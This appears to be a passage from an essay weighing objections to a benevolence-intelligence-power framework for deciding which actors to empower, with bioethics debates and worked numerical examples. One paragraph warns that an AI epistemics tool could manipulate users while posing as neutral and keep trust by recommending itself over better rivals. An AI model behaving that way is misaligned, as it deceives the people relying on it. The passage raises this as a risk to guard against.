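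The effect also depends on which part of the government receives the systems. Vaintrob reported that the Department of Defense accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that adoption had accelerated but remained concentrated in a few large agencies. A programme to help the government adopt AI might therefore mostly strengthen the armed forces and do little for the agencies that oversee AI companies. Vaintrob's proposals include hiring more technical staff and properly funding the National Institute of Standards and Technology. These changes would make the government better at judging AI products and less dependent on the companies that sell them.

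The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, may be a case in which an actor's power grew faster than the accuracy of its beliefs. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the cause remains unsettled.

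The possible explanations suggest different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, faster targeting gave the armed forces more power to act on a false belief, and they needed better information or more time to check it. If somebody ignored warnings, the armed forces already had the right information, and more of it might not have helped. The commenter who replied to Muehlhauser had suggested clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI, a measure that fits this second possibility.

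Stability is another reason to be more careful about supplying AI systems than about giving briefings. An AI system stays for whoever governs next, whereas officials take much of what they learn with them when they leave. MacAskill suggests requiring AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, buying military AI from several providers, and having more than one branch of government oversee it. A supplier worried about a future government could ask for these safeguards in the first contract, while officials are willing to accept them.

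## What are the main objections, and do they succeed?

The main objections weaken BIP as a way to choose which well-meaning actor to empower, but they weaken its warnings about hostile and misguided actors much less.

### Judging the tool instead of the actor

Carl Shulman, commenting on Aird and Shovelain's post, worried that people tend to use "power" to mean something an actor can apply to any goal, good or bad. Money works like that, but many other sources of power come with restrictions. A scientist who gains prestige through reproducible research can't easily use it to promote pseudoscience, because the norms that rewarded the research also expose fake results. Elected politicians have to keep the public's approval. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, may influence many donors, but most of them wouldn't take its advice to fund a charity that had failed in large randomised trials.

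Shulman concluded that people who want to do good should give special weight to asymmetric tools, which help good or true causes more than bad or false ones, no matter who uses them. Shulman's examples were science, debate and betting. Stefan Schubert inferred from this that a funder could build structures, norms and practices that enable anyone to do good effectively, perhaps while also giving flexible power to actors who seem benevolent and intelligent.

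The numerical model illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose one actor is well-meaning (b = 0.8) and another is hostile (b = −0.8), both with i = 0.6 and P = 1. If a funder gives both enough money to double their power, the first adds 0.28 to total value and the second subtracts 0.68, a net loss of 0.40. If a tool doubles the first actor's power but adds only 10% to the second's, total value rises by 0.21. The tool raises total value as long as it adds less than about 41% to the hostile actor's power, and nobody has to identify which actor is hostile.

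Aird agreed with Shulman but argued that the definitions technically cover the point, because power is defined as whatever helps an actor carry out its plans. A tool that is more useful for good plans therefore gives more power to benevolent actors. Aird added two footnotes to make this clearer, and accepted that a framework for assessing the tool directly may often be better.

This reply saves the definition but makes the framework harder to use. If power depends on an actor's plans, nobody can say how much power a grant provides until they know what the recipient will do with it. Users then can't estimate benevolence and power separately, which was much of the reason for having separate factors. The reply also doesn't help with the hard part, which is working out whom an intervention helps and whom it hinders. BIP gives users no method for this, even though they can sometimes do it without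 rating any actors. For example, they can study a law protecting whistleblowers and find that it helps honest employees and hinders managers with something to hide.

Halffull, the commenter who asked how easily ideas pass to malevolent actors, also asked how much easier the tool is to use for good than for harm, and how likely the people who receive it are to keep it to themselves. Whether they share it matters less if the tool is much easier to use for good. But if it works equally well for attackers and defenders, it is only as safe as the least careful person who has it. Aird replied that anyone who would spread a harmful idea presumably either doesn't care about the consequences or doesn't foresee them, which is a reason not to give that person more power. For actions that work mainly by spreading information, though, Aird might rely less on BIP than on the idea of information hazards,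 which are risks that arise from spreading true information.

Some recent proposals aim to build asymmetric tools with AI. Cotton-Barratt, Vaintrob and Sourbut (2026), in *Some tools for collective epistemics*, suggest that if people could more easily tell what is trustworthy, speakers might have more reason to be honest. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* (April 2026) describes software that would trace a claim's origin, flag persuasive but misleading wording, or show how accurate a speaker has been. Politicians might switch to subtler language, but a claim's origin is hard to fake, so tracing could still favour honest speakers overall.

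Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that someone with an agenda could build a tool that looks like a neutral guide to the truth and use it to manipulate people. A mediocre tool could also win trust early and keep it by recommending itself over better rivals. As AI takes over more of the development work, anyone with enough computing power, responsible or not, may be able to build such tools. Forethought recommends opening the tools to outside audits, so someone would still have to judge the builder, or at least check the builder's work.

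An asymmetric tool may also favour something other than the long-term good. Democracy, for example, favours policies that today's voters like, and people born two centuries from now can't vote.

Shulman's objection succeeds against using BIP alone. The recipient's values are crucial when a funder is offering cash, political office or computing power, and BIP's questions are the right ones to ask. Those values matter much less when the funder is supporting a standard for reproducible research. The funder would then do better to check what the standard rewards and who controls it.

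### The cost of raising each factor

Aird and Shovelain's ranking assumes that all three factors are equally tractable. Marisa Jurczyk doubted that this holds for benevolence and suspected, with less confidence, that intelligence is easier to raise than power. Aird's answer was to pair BIP with a separate estimate of how tractable and neglected each specific change is.

For the same money, raising intelligence can add more value than raising benevolence. Suppose six officials have mildly harmful aims (b = −0.2) and fairly good judgement (i = 0.6). Raising b by 0.1 in one official adds 0.06 to V, while raising i by 0.1 adds 0.03. If the gain in b takes a year of coaching at $60,000 and the gain in i takes a $10,000 course, a funder with $60,000 can coach one official and gain 0.06, or train all six and gain 0.18. The course is the better choice whenever it costs less than half as much per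 official as the coaching.

The low price of training can also multiply harm. If all six officials were hostile (b = −0.8), training them would lower V by 0.18. If two were hostile, training all six would raise V by only 0.06, the same as coaching one official, and if three were, V would not change. Coaching adds 0.06 even if the funder picks a hostile official by mistake. So tractability can reverse the ranking, but a funder has to check whether a change is good before counting its low cost as an advantage.

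This objection makes the ranking a poor guide to spending, because the ranking depends on an untested assumption. Aird guessed that much of the necessary research didn't exist, and that nobody had compiled the rest in a usable form. The objection doesn't refute BIP itself, which was never a method for estimating costs.

### Improving values before abilities

Bioethicists have had a similar dispute about drugs, genetic changes and brain implants. Aird and Shovelain don't cite it, but it tests the idea that people should have better values before they get better abilities.

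In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that moral enhancement, which would make people more altruistic and fair, is more urgent than cognitive enhancement, which would improve abilities such as memory and attention. They reasoned that faster scientific progress would give a small malicious minority better weapons, and that it is much easier to cause irreversible devastation than to do enough good to make up for it. They compared further progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, and wrote that entering it would be "almost crazy".

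The claim that harming is easier than helping makes a big difference in the numerical model. With hostile aims at b = −0.8, it takes more than four hostile actors to outweigh one misguided actor's gain from better judgement. But if hostile aims are ten times as harmful (b = −8), one hostile actor cancels the gains from almost six misguided ones.

The bioethicist John Harris replied that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement, because reasoning and education are the reliable route to better conduct. Harris also doubted that harming is always easier than helping, citing the campaigns against smallpox and polio, and argued that people would die every day that cognitive progress was delayed. The main difficulty with this reply is that people often know what is right and don't do it. Institutions do the same. For example, a company can teach its managers ethics and still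 promote the ones who bring in the most money. Harris's reply works best for misguided actors, who already want to do good.

Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, pointed out that moral enhancement needs scientific advances that cognitive enhancement could speed up, as Persson and Savulescu had partly acknowledged. Holding back cognitive enhancement would therefore delay moral enhancement too. Fenton also rejected the lottery comparison, because the gains from science could be large for the many people who live with disease, disability or crop failure. Failing to enhance cognition also risks catastrophe, because more capable scientists, economists and politicians might solve problems such as climate change in time.

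To resolve this impasse, Gordon and Ragonese suggest in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that researchers working on moral enhancement should get cognitive enhancement first, under careful regulation. Once they had developed safe and effective moral enhancement, other people could have cognitive enhancement if they accepted moral enhancement first. This is close to BIP's advice to direct knowledge towards benevolent recipients, but a person's research topic is weak evidence of their values.

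Fenton's point also applies to institutions, but less strongly. Finding out which rules make a ministry serve the public takes research and skilled officials. But people can already change an institution's aims through elections, courts and company boards, so reformers can work on improving an institution's values without waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, deny that anyone can cleanly separate cognitive from moral enhancement. They imagine Derek, who spends so much time memorising sports statistics that his relationships and everyday decisions suffer. Derek knows more facts than most people but lacks wisdom, which Carter and Gordon consider part of a flourishing mind. They also consider wisdom a moral good, partly because many philosophers think that a wise person can't be wicked. Moral emotions, in turn, seem to involve judgements.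 To be grateful, for example, you have to think that someone has done you a favour.

Aird and Shovelain noticed a similar overlap. In a footnote to their post, they write that some writers use "wisdom" for roughly what "intelligence" means in BIP, but that "wisdom" sometimes seems to include benevolence too.

The overlap doesn't remove the danger that worried Persson and Savulescu. A drug that improves memory wouldn't make a terrorist wise, and Carter and Gordon accept that cognitive enhancement doesn't guarantee moral enhancement. Their practical advice is more useful. They suggest judging an enhancement by how well it works, whether it encourages people to treat each other better, and whether it makes destructive technology more likely, rather than by whether it is moral or cognitive. Someone planning a course on pandemics for a health ministry could ask the same questions, since the course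 might make officials care more about future outbreaks as well as know more about them.

BIP has no rule that values must always come first, and none of this supports adding one. Improving values first makes the most sense when the recipients may be hostile and the knowledge could help them cause a catastrophe.

### Deciding who is benevolent

BIP measures benevolence against a goal that people dispute. RomeoStevens, another commenter on the post, imagined a world in which leaders who held a peace summit without taking the drug MDMA together would seem not to be trying. Sparrow objects in *Better Living Through Chemistry* that describing a drug's effects as moral enhancement relies on a contested account of what it is to act morally. Sparrow adds that, by the same reasoning, alcohol, marijuana and ecstasy (MDMA) could also make people "more moral".

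Even the purely impartial altruists at the top of Aird and Shovelain's ranking can want very different futures. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure with someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants. Both favour better health today because it helps with either. With far more advanced technology, the first might aim for a state of uniform bliss in which people have hardly any preferences left, which the second might see as a terrible waste. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral views today to people who have each walked ten metres from the same spot and are still close together, but could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

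Ratings of benevolence are therefore least reliable for an actor powerful enough to shape the whole future, even though that is when values matter most. They are more reliable for actors with modest power, whose choices mostly concern things that nearly everyone wants.

This would be less of a problem if powerful people tended to reach the right values given enough time and good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree with the surprising number of their draft readers who thought this might be true even of a global dictator. Today's politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, then ask them how to put it into practice, and people with superintelligent advisers might do the same. If objective moral truths exist, they may seem too alien for most people to act on. If they don't exist, there is little reason to expect people who start with different values to end up with the same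 ones.

Grant-makers who use BIP may also mistake agreement with themselves for benevolence. People tend to see the past few centuries as a time of moral progress, but they are judging by values they inherited from that period. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total wellbeing. On that view, the fall in family sizes may have been an enormous loss. The United States would have more than a billion people today if its fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman. Yet few grant-makers would rate a policymaker as less benevolent for welcoming smaller families.

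Misjudging an actor's benevolence does more harm with some kinds of help than with others. Suppose a funder doesn't know whether an actor is well-meaning (b = 0.8) or hostile (b = −0.8). If the actor's intelligence is i = 0.6, doubling its power is worthwhile only if the funder is more than 71% sure that it is well-meaning. Raising its intelligence from 0.3 to 0.6 is worthwhile if the funder is more than 19% sure. Funders who doubt their ability to judge character should therefore prefer to offer training and information, unless the knowledge is dangerous, and be much more cautious about giving money or positions of authority.

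Aird and Shovelain's best defence is that some differences in benevolence are clear. People who disagree about the ideal future can still agree not to help a sadist or a would-be dictator. They could also agree to favour actors who are willing to compromise. Aird and Shovelain suggest that more benevolent actors may be more willing to make moral trades, in which people with different values each concede what matters more to the other. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, a group with common-sense values gets the Milky Way and a group of total utilitarians gets every other galaxy we can reach, so each gets nearly everything it wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such deals are the most likely route to a nearly ideal future if only a narrow range of futures would be that good.

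Moral trade works only if more than one group has something to offer, which is another reason not to concentrate power in one apparently benevolent actor. The objection therefore succeeds against fine rankings of well-meaning actors, but it doesn't undermine the case for refusing to help clearly dangerous ones.

### When power changes values

An accurate assessment of an actor's values may become inaccurate once the actor gains power. EdoArad thought that power changes people's benevolence by altering their incentives and their view of life.

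Power may also free people to act on values they had kept in check. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people have strong practical reasons to go along with the morals of those around them, because unusual views attract disapproval and make cooperation harder. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a divine revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Someone with enough power can ignore such pressure. Good behaviour before taking office is therefore weaker evidence of good values than it seems.

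Evidence from billionaires' giving suggests that funders shouldn't count on power to improve an actor's values. People might give away a larger share of their money as they get richer, because they run out of useful things to buy for themselves. But MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their $16 trillion of wealth, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. These figures don't show that wealth made anyone less generous, because they don't track individuals as they get richer.

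In the model, a well-meaning actor with b = 0.8, i = 0.6 and P = 1 has a V of 0.28. Doubling its power would raise V to 0.56 if its values stayed the same. A fall in b to 0.57 would cancel that gain, and if b fell below 0.33 the actor would do harm. A funder should therefore look for actors well above the power threshold and prefer help that can be withdrawn, such as an annual grant, which, unlike a permanent endowment, gives the recipient a reason to keep behaving well.
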